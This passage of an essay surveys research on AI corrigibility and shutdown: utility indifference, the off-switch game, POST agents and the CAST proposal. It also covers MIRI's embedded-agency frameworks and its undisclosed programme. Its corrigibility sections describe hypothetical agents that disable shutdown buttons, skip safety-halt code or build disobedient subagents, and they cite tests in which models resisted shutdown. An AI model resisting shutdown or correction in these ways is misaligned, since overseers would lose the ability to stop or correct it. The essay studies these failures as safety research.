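The agent meets the first requirement but ignores the fourth. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. Including code that brings the machines to a safe halt would lower U_N by 0.01, and without that code U_S would be −1,000 after a press. If the agent leaves the code out, its correction becomes 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so it still scores 10 after a press. If it includes the code, it scores 9.99. The agent therefore leaves the code out, however dangerous the runaway machines would be.

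The correction compensates the agent for the damage because it includes U_S with a minus sign. The LessWrong article *Utility indifference* concludes that one should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, one aim of the technique had been to preserve the switch through self-modification.

The second and third requirements fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm. If an existing arm would press the button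 on heads, the agent has a similar reason to remove it. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

Soares and colleagues noticed the resemblance to evidential decision theory and thought that reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the problem, but MIRI never found a general method for such reasoning. The failure involving successors looked harder to repair, because the technique works by compensating the agent. They also had no good definition of U_S, since an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping at once but might need days to stop safely.

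Later work found conditions under which agents like this behave well. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs an agent and proves that, within stated limits, it satisfies the five requirements and a sixth. *Human Control* (2023) shows that indifference is enough if, among other things, people stay vigilant and can still switch off the agent and its subagents, no matter what the agent did beforehand. These conditions assume much of what the fourth requirement was supposed to secure, and *Human Control* warns that an indifferent agent may build subagents that don't obey.

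*Absolutist AI* (2023) says corrigibility research has reached "something of an impasse". It proposes an agent that would rather nobody pressed the button but has an absolute duty not to interfere. The agent would look for loopholes in its duties, so the designers would still face the alignment problem of specifying them precisely and training them in reliably. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) gives up the third requirement and makes shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that escapes control will switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might do harm to provoke a shutdown, a danger that *Shutdown-seeking AI* considers less serious.

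### Deferring because the human knows better

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the assumption that the agent should treat its goal as settled. The paper describes a robot that is designed to do whatever is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to her, *U*, only she knows. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to press the off switch.

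| Robot's choice | She presses | She doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action's value, *U*, is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. A rational human presses the switch only if *U* is negative.

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
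- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Switch itself off: 0

Waiting beats the next best choice by 4 because the robot learns something from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human the robot never loses by waiting, and that it strictly gains if it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Unlike the indifferent agent, this robot has a reason to keep its off switch working.

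The reason gets weaker as the robot becomes more certain. At 99% confidence that the action is good, it gains only 0.1 by waiting. If she also makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth about 8.9 and acting at once is worth 9.8, so the robot bypasses the switch. At 60% confidence it would put up with the same error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

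Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance that she lets the action go ahead rises with *U*, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement both favour waiting. Bypassing the switch is sometimes right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers can't make a robot as uncertain as they like, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use.

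The result depends on what each side can observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot with another way to learn *U* might disable the switch, learn *U*, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the absence of another way to learn *U* among the conditions on the result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot that sees everything the human sees has no reason to defer, even to a perfectly rational human. Giving the human more information, or the robot less, can even make the robot defer less.

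Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagined an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

With MIRI's support, Carey (2017) turned the objection into a calculation in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's general model of a robot learning what a human wants. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to value the bad outcome at +54.

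In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and the risky action is bad. The human tells it to shut down, but it already believes that the action is worth 54, so it learns nothing from her instruction and goes ahead. She loses an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 she can gain at best. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, she can ask for the safe action and press the button if the robot does anything else. She then averages 0.9. But the robot will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can.

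Carey also tried a simple form of indifference, which gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. The robot then accepts shutdown if it would lose slightly by avoiding the button, but avoids the button if it could gain slightly by doing so, perhaps by reusing the button's hardware.

This is a strong objection, because people want a shutdown button for cases in which something else has already gone wrong. The off-switch game makes the robot's obedience depend on its beliefs about human values, and those beliefs may be what went wrong. Carey wanted obedience to depend on one small component that engineers could check. Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something terrible may happen, and that a system needs only a modest grasp of human preferences to take it seriously. That may be true of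 many faulty systems, though not of the ones Carey describes.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for a way to keep an agent safe even if its goal is badly wrong. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show that an ordinary agent will nearly always prefer either to be shut down or to keep running. The theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If such an agent is indifferent between two outcomes, any improvement to one makes it prefer that one, so the value of shutdown has to be set exactly to keep the agent indifferent.

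Incomplete preferences are less fragile. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavour a single score cannot represent these preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent. When such an agent has to choose between a short life and a long one, it chooses at random, however good either is.

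An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley replies that in the real world an agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so every option leaves some chance of each length of life. With some further assumptions, he proves that a POST agent will never give up something it values merely to shift probability from one length to another. For example, if the paperclip agent is shut down, it makes nothing whether or not it jammed the button. If it isn't shut down, it makes ten paperclips by leaving the button alone and nine by jamming it. It therefore leaves the button alone without caring what its operators want, even though jamming it would produce more paperclips on average.

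The proof applies only when resisting shutdown would get the agent fewer paperclips for a given length of life. If the agent could get more paperclips for every length of life by dismantling the button for parts, as in Carey's example, it would dismantle the button. Thornley also narrowed the problem to making an agent that can be shut down, while the 2015 definition of corrigibility includes accepting modification, repairing safety measures and passing these traits on to successors.

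Thorstad's main complaint is that POST agents can perform badly. Suppose an agent has two steps to collect coins, or five if it presses a button that delays shutdown, and it can collect many more coins in the longer life. A POST agent still takes the shorter life half the time, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because you will be richer for not paying whether or not you go to jail. Thornley's answer to this kind of case is that a taxpayer prefers freedom to jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. That makes the agent consistent, but Thorstad is right that its users may want the extra coins.

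### Training such agents

Thornley and his colleagues have tried his proposal on trained systems, which is unusual in this field. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested it on simple agents in a single grid world. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models.

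They train an agent on the same puzzle many times without letting it remember its earlier choices, and pay it less for repeating the same length of life. A coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *i* is the number of the attempt, *a* counts the earlier attempts in which it chose this length, *k* is the number of lengths available and *m* is the most it could collect in a life of this length. They set λ to 0.9. On the fifth attempt with two lengths available, an agent that has chosen the long life every time gets 0.9², or 81%, of the usual reward for choosing it again. If it has chosen each length twice, it gets the full reward. Since it can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

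On grids they had not seen in training, these agents were 11% or 18% better, depending on the training algorithm, than ordinarily trained agents at collecting the coins available for their chosen length. The team had not expected this and suggested that choosing at random reduces overfitting.

The language-model results are closer to the original question. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later LessWrong account of the experiments, describes tests that offer a model gambles in which it can give something up to make a later shutdown more likely. Training cut the average probability of the model doing so from 62% to 30% in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, this was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and afterwards on 1% or fewer. These results are encouraging because the training prompts contained no such gambles.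 But Thornley's theorem describes an agent that never makes this choice, and these models still make it about a quarter of the time. The Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when a delay was better for every length of life.

When a reader asked about subagents, the reply was that POST doesn't guarantee an agent won't build them. It would do so if that looked like a good move for every length of life. Exact copies would share its neutrality, and it wouldn't go to extra trouble to build them in secret, so people would have a chance to notice. This improves on the indifferent agent but still leaves the fourth requirement of 2015 unmet.

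The two main lines of work may be compatible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a case in which a robot assists a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know. The paper adds a shutdown instruction to every action and requires that preferences about the task not depend on preferences about shutdown.

### Correction as the only goal, or the first

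Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, thinks the trouble comes from giving the agent any goal besides corrigibility. In *0. CAST*, the opening post of a series on "corrigibility as singular target", he proposed training an AI system to have corrigibility as its only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies this to large general-purpose models, whose overriding objective would be to keep chosen people able to guide, correct and control them. The models would do useful work because those people asked for it. Harms's proposal removes the 2015 paper's fifth requirement, so the agent has no separate task that would go better if nobody could interrupt it.

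Much then depends on what counts as control. An assistant changes people's minds whenever it tells them something, and Harms considers distinguishing informing from manipulating the hardest part of the idea. He later found that his mathematical definition would reward an agent for ruining the world. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, doubts in *AI Corrigibility Debate* that an early attempt at the plan would make a superintelligent system behave any better. Almost nobody has tried the idea on smaller systems. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, there were no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers on it.

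*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its job. The job has the lowest weight, and the weights are so far apart that no success at the job can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in one round of the partially observable off-switch game. A second theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It bounds the probability that the system breaks any of the safety conditions, provided the system has learned each score with only a small average error and plans almost optimally.

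Nayebi's proposal is the only one of these with a theorem about successors that also allows for errors in learning. But it still requires training a measure of honesty or deference that is accurate even in situations unlike those in training, which Nayebi names as the main remaining problem. A large sign error like Carey's would fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

AI developers have adopted the concept without the mathematics. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee, correct, retrain or shut them down. Claude may object and may decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to get its way. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given a model bad values without the model or anyone else noticing. It wants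 the priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, a case in which the off-switch game gives an agent no reason to wait. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, forbids them to pursue self-preservation or avoid shutdown as ends in themselves.

Harms's supporters see a danger in this approach. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* argues that AI companies are on course to give their systems goals that conflict with corrigibility, and that corrigibility will then fail. Anthropic does give Claude other values. It asks Claude to weigh them together, with safety generally taking priority, whereas Nayebi would rank them strictly. Nobody has shown which arrangement works better in a trained model. Cullen and colleagues note that several teams have observed leading models resisting shutdown or correction in artificial tests.

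### What changed after 2015

Most of the progress came from people outside MIRI who changed the problem. Soares and colleagues had asked how to add a shutdown button to an agent with a fixed goal. The Berkeley group made the agent uncertain about its goal, and Thornley dropped the assumption that its preferences are complete. Soares and colleagues had suspected that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation, but they didn't know what could replace it.

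The newcomers brought old ideas. The Berkeley result is a version of a standard theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker, and the economist Robert Aumann wrote about incomplete preferences in 1962. The field therefore lacked people who knew these ideas and thought of applying them to shutdown. This partly fits the insight explanation, since more researchers with MIRI's training might not have helped much. But it also suggests that wider recruiting could have brought the ideas in sooner.

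Since then the shortage of labour has been easier to see. Testing Thornley's idea on language models took two small open models and a single pass through 2,048 training prompts, and nobody had yet run an experiment on Harms's proposal more than a year after he published it. A competent newcomer could do this kind of work without first making a theoretical discovery.

The changes to the problem also make the progress look larger than it is. An agent that won't spend resources to avoid shutdown is easier to design than one that helps people correct it and builds only successors that do the same. For the second kind of agent, the only results so far are proofs that assume the hardest parts of training have gone well.

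## New mathematical frameworks for agents inside their environment

Embedded agents are hard to analyze partly because the standard mathematics of choice and learning describes agents that stand outside their world. From 2020, Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames and finite factored sets to replace parts of that mathematics, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for the same purpose. MIRI valued such frameworks because research often stalls when people view a problem in the wrong terms or have no simple formalism for testing an intuition.

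### The standard model

In the standard model, an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent and the environment both last for the whole interaction, and a fixed channel of inputs and outputs connects them.

The agent learns by Bayesian updating, and the usual guarantees assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard bound on the agent's total prediction error. The bound is proportional to log(1/*w*), where *w* is the agent's initial weight on the true environment. Cutting that weight from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound. But if the true environment is not among the hypotheses, *w* is zero and the agent has no guarantee.

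In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objected that the model fixes one boundary between agent and environment and one way of describing the world. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she speaks.

Kosoy and Appel objected to the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. Simulating a world that contains the agent takes more computation than the agent has, so it can't run any hypothesis that describes that world exactly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also cites "no-free-lunch" theorems, which rule out listing every conceivable environment.

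### Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is an option for the agent, each column is a way the environment might be, and each cell is the resulting world. Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) give the example of an agent that can choose whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
| Leave the umbrella | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

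A property of the world is a set of cells. "The agent has an umbrella" is the top row, and "it rains" is the left column.

- The agent can ensure a property if at least one row lies entirely inside it.
- The agent can prevent a property if at least one row lies entirely outside it.
- The agent controls a property if it can do both.

This agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It does not control the rain, because each row has a rainy cell and a sunny one. It can ensure that it stays dry by taking the umbrella, but no row guarantees that it gets wet, so it does not control whether it gets wet.

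The agent observes a property if it can make its behaviour depend on that property. More exactly, for any two rows there must be a row that matches the first wherever the property holds and the second everywhere else. The agent above can't observe the rain, because no row means "take the umbrella only if it rains". Adding that row, and another for taking the umbrella only in the sun, lets the agent observe the rain and also control whether its umbrella matches the weather. The frame therefore defines counterparts to inputs and outputs without assuming a channel.

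Under this definition, no agent can observe what it controls. If an agent could both control and observe whether it has an umbrella, it could adopt the policy of having one exactly when it has none, which is impossible. Oddly, an agent with only one option counts as observing everything, while an agent with complete control over the world counts as observing nothing.

Garrabrant also added a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now includes that outcome, so the agent can no longer even guarantee that it has an umbrella, and it controls nothing. It regains control under the assumption that no meteor strikes. The frame can therefore include worlds in which the agent never exists.

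The boundary between agent and environment can also move. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), written for philosophers, describes two ways to get a smaller agent from a larger one. An agent can commit itself to fewer options, as a driver does by ruling out the country road. Or an observer can take the point of view of one player in a team and treat the teammates' choices as part of the environment. The paper proves that every case of one agent being part of another combines these two steps.

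This is relevant to subsystem alignment, which concerns conflict within an agent. But the framework describes only what agents could do. It has no probabilities, and Garrabrant and his co-authors left a theory of utility for later, so it cannot yet represent the risk that part of an agent will pursue its own goal.

### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant had hoped to recover time from these tables but later judged that they mostly failed to capture it. He tried another approach in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021). Researchers can often use Judea Pearl's methods to infer from statistics alone which of several variables came first, but they must first choose the variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, will start with the wrong ones. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

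Suppose someone flips a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and writes down 1 for heads or 0 for tails. They then flip a second coin to decide whether the digit to its right will be the same or the opposite. The second coin gives "same" 90% of the time. An observer sees many finished pairs but doesn't know the procedure that produced them.

| Pair | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 72% | 8% | 2% | 18% |

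The observer can ask what the left digit is, what the right digit is, and whether they match. The left digit is 1 in 80% of pairs and the digits match in 90%. Both are true in 72%, which is 80% of 90%, so these two facts are independent. The right digit is 1 in 74% of pairs, and it depends on both the left digit and whether the digits match.

A factored set describes the outcomes through a list of basic questions, or factors, where each combination of answers picks out exactly one outcome. The history of any other question is the smallest set of factors that settles it. One question comes before another if its history is contained in the other's and is smaller. Garrabrant proved that two questions have no factors in common exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The observer can now work out the order of the digits:

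1. The right digit and the match together settle the left digit. Every factor in the left digit's history is therefore in the history of the right digit or of the match.
2. The left digit and the match are independent, so their histories do not overlap. The left digit's whole history must then lie inside the right digit's.
3. By the same argument, the match's history lies inside the right digit's. It isn't empty, because the answer varies.
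4. The right digit's history therefore contains the left digit's and something more, so the left digit came first.

The conclusion holds for any factored set that fits the data, even one with hidden factors. It does assume that the independence in step 2 is not a coincidence of these particular percentages.

The method fails if both coins are fair. All four pairs are then equally likely, and any two of the three facts are independent. The same argument would imply both that the left digit comes before the right and that the right comes before the left. Garrabrant wanted to apply the method to a logical inductor's probabilities to learn which mathematical facts depend on which. He expected four equally likely outcomes to come up often there and had no solution. This blocked a possible route to logical counterfactuals.

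Factored sets help explain why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't. Suppose the pair is 11 and someone asks what would have happened if the right digit had been 0. Changing the second flip would make the pair 10, while changing the first would make it 00. The question has no single answer because it does not specify which factor changed.

Garrabrant also gave a new definition of observation. An agent observes an event if its choice cannot affect whether the event happens and, when the event does not happen, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent's choice affects what is in the box, so the agent does not observe the contents in this sense. In counterfactual mugging, an agent asked for $100 after the coin lands heads has not observed heads, because its willingness to pay still matters if the coin lands tails.

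Another possible use involves decisions that seem circular. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, describes a chess player whose move depends on her guess about the reply, which depends on her move. Garrabrant suggested treating the guess as a less detailed version of the outcome, so that the guess can come before the move and the full outcome after it.

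### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Appel started with the agent's beliefs instead of its boundary. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they posted in 2020, the agent doesn't try to identify the exact environment. It learns properties of the environment, such as "every other digit is 0". Each hypothesis is a set containing all the probability distributions that have the property, and the agent assigns no probabilities within the set. It chooses the policy π that does best in the worst case:

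maximise over π: the minimum, over every μ in the set, of E(*U*, given μ and π)

Here *U* is the agent's reward and E is its expected value. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy." If no real opponent exists, the agent will do better than this guarantee.

Beliefs made of sets of distributions are not new. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces them to work by Isaac Levi in 1980 and Peter Walley in 1991. Kosoy and Appel needed a way to update such beliefs that would not make the agent abandon a good plan. In their example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

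- In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Policy | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | **0.5** |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
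| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The agent plans to say "tails" every time. Then the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The worst case is 0 for both answers, so it has no reason to keep to its plan.

Kosoy and Appel therefore add to each environment the value the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. This is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse.

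- Say "heads": 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in Reverse, so the worst case is 0.25
- Say "tails": 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in Reverse, so the worst case is 0.5

The agent says "tails", as planned. Like an updateless agent, it considers what might have happened, but it also has a rule for learning from what it sees.

For problems with predictors, Kosoy and Appel use what they call the Nirvana trick. The hypothesis includes an environment for each possible prediction, and an agent whose action contradicts the prediction receives an infinite reward. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the following payoffs.

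| | Predictor expected only B | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case is always that the predictor was right, so the agent takes only box B. With some repairs, the infinite version covers every problem that updateless decision theory can express, though the mathematics is ugly. A tidier version with finite rewards covers fewer problems. The trick relies on a hypothesis that already describes the predictor, so an agent can't use the trick by itself to work out which parts of the world are predicting or copying it.

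Kosoy also extended the theory to naturalized induction, the problem from the 2014 agenda of how an agent learns about a world that contains it. She discussed this extension, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in the 2022 AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

People often complain that the theory is hard to learn. adamShimi, who wrote an explanation of it in January 2021, found the original posts too dense to understand fully. In 2023 someone offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. Kosoy and Appel's own introduction now refers newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

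Other doubts concern the theory itself. The worst-case rule cannot help choose a policy if the set includes an environment where every policy fails equally badly, because all policies then have the same worst case. It is also unclear in general which sets of environments an agent can learn. Learning seems possible when there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never undo, but the real world has plenty of them. The theory also describes an ideal reasoner, and the first dangerous AI systems may not closely resemble one.

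Later work has turned to simpler settings where researchers can prove more. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives each option a set of possible distributions and studies algorithms with limited expected regret, meaning how far they fall short of a standard. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation such learning takes. It compares the learner with what an agent that knew the true set could guarantee in the worst case, an easier standard than the best result in hindsight. The 2026 paper on reinforcement learning presents working agents for small, finite problems.

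### Agents that predict themselves

Infra-Bayesianism drops the requirement that one of the agent's hypotheses be true. Meulemans and colleagues, a team of 13 at Google and Google DeepMind that includes AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, found a way to keep that requirement. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations.

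An agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this follows from preferring simple hypotheses. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the agent and 1,000 to describe another agent, but only 1,200 to describe both because they share code. By their rough formula, the agent's initial beliefs give this pair about 2⁸⁰⁰ times as much weight as they would if the two were unrelated.

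The hard part is making the list of hypotheses complete, since it has to include universes with other agents that learn in the same way. Wyeth and colleagues had already used reflective oracles to solve this for agents that regard themselves as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues extended that solution to embedded agents. They also built an alternative to the oracles, a predictor that can consistently predict universes containing agents that use it. They proved that such agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are related to the other agents' choices.

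But these beliefs can also trap an agent. For any fixed policy, some initial beliefs make that policy look best. The agent may take any departure from the policy as evidence that it lives in a terrible universe, so it never departs and never finds out that it was wrong. The learning agent in the five-and-ten problem gets stuck on the $5 in much the same way, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest the same remedy, more active exploration.

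They see a practical parallel in today's large AI models, many of which also predict both actions and observations. But those models learn by gradient descent, and nobody knows how to make gradient descent reliably approximate the ideal reasoning in the theorems.

### Followers and the 2014 list

Only a few people appear to have built on Garrabrant's two frameworks. Herrmann and Lopez-Wild helped him present Cartesian frames to philosophers. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses the frames to model agents because they separate an agent from its environment while still treating the agent as part of the world. Garrabrant alone wrote the 2021 paper on finite factored sets, with comments from eight people.

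Infra-Bayesianism has a larger following, and its followers wrote several of the explanations and the two papers from 2026. Its history gives some support to the labour explanation. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel wrote that there was plenty of "shovel-ready work" and invited people with the right mathematical skills to join. Finite factored sets also came with well-defined open questions, such as whether a program can always decide if one event must come before another. Inventing the frameworks was different from this kind of work. According to Appel, almost all the ideas and theorems in the first infra-Bayesian posts were Kosoy's.

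None of this work solved a problem on the 2014 list. Meulemans and colleagues came closest on naturalized induction, since their agent learns about a world that contains it. But the agent relies on a predictor or oracle that no computer can fully implement, and the 2014 agenda requires an agent smaller than its world. For logical counterfactuals, finite factored sets can show when a question about an alternative is well posed, but only after someone has found the factors.

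## The undisclosed programme of 2017 to 2020 and MIRI's statements of failure

Unlike most of the work described so far, MIRI's largest research effort from 2017 to 2020 was not public. In December 2020, MIRI said that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI had expected it, unlike agent foundations, to speed up as more people joined, so it roughly doubled its research team.

### What MIRI disclosed

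The programme grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Fallenstein had started a forerunner in about 2015. MIRI (2017) explained the programme's purpose in an appeal to donors, arguing that the builders of a very capable AI system would have to be able to explain what each part of the system was working on and how the parts interacted. It compared this to secure software, which experts design so that they can explain simply why it has no unforeseen holes. MIRI expected that most approaches to AI would produce systems that took years to align afterwards, if anyone could align them at all, so it wanted to influence the choice of approach.

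Nate Soares's 2018 update named three research themes. The most ambitious was to find new foundations for optimisation. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works on a huge range of tasks but produces systems that are hard to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method that people could understand and steer from the start, even if it was slower or less efficient. Another theme was to work out parts of thinking that could be transparent by design, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. The third was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment.

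Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language whose strict type system rejects programs with parts that do not fit together. This gave researchers a quick check on their work, and Soares thought the programme offered more such guidance than agent foundations did. MIRI could therefore be less strict about whether recruits shared its research taste. It wanted people as good as a top programmer at Google, but did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience.

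Soares gave few technical details. He hoped the work would shed light on questions such as whether there is a watertight way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. He warned that the new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and that working demonstrations only weakly supported his belief that the research was making progress.

Charlie Steiner raised a technical doubt on LessWrong under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the update. Steiner argued that a new method might not make a system that recognises cats much easier to understand, because the system will be very complicated whatever kind of model it uses. Steiner thought it might help to build the system from small reusable units, each the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. MIRI described its research themes too generally for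 readers to tell whether it had a better answer.

### Why the results stayed private

MIRI began withholding more of its results in early 2017, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). By late 2018 it had a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which most results stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

MIRI withheld its research partly because it feared speeding up dangerous AI. Soares illustrated this concern with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for each result, so the user knows how large the error could be. It never makes a calculation faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two a good theory of alignment would resemble.

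Soares also thought secrecy helped researchers think. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from it.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors, and it would lose some collaboration with outsiders working on the same problems. He still predicted that the policy would speed up research overall.

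Readers on LessWrong were divided. Ben Pace found the argument about focus convincing but thought the policy very bad for building a field. A doctoral student who planned a dissertation on related problems worried about spending it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were preparing by reading its published work.

One drawback of non-disclosure was that outsiders could not tell whether Soares had solved one of the central problems on the 2014 list. He wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, the question of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. MIRI (2018) considered some of that year's public results small compared with his forthcoming paper. The paper was still forthcoming in May 2019, and it was not among the major write-ups that MIRI listed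 that December.

The policy also made the record of the Agent Foundations agenda harder to interpret. MIRI scored its public progress on each part of the agenda from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizeable). The table combines the scores from MIRI's 2017 review and its *2018 in review* (2019).

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
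| Robust delegation | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

All three scores fell in 2018. The research may have slowed, or MIRI may have published less of it. More of the year's work stayed private than Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations research, had expected when he made his predictions. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress.

### Staff and spending

MIRI had once planned to level off at $3–4 million a year and 13 to 17 research staff. In late 2017 it set out to hire about ten more researchers within two years, most of them software engineers. It now expected the funding it could use well to grow in proportion to the number of researchers it added, and it did not expect to run out of important work for them.

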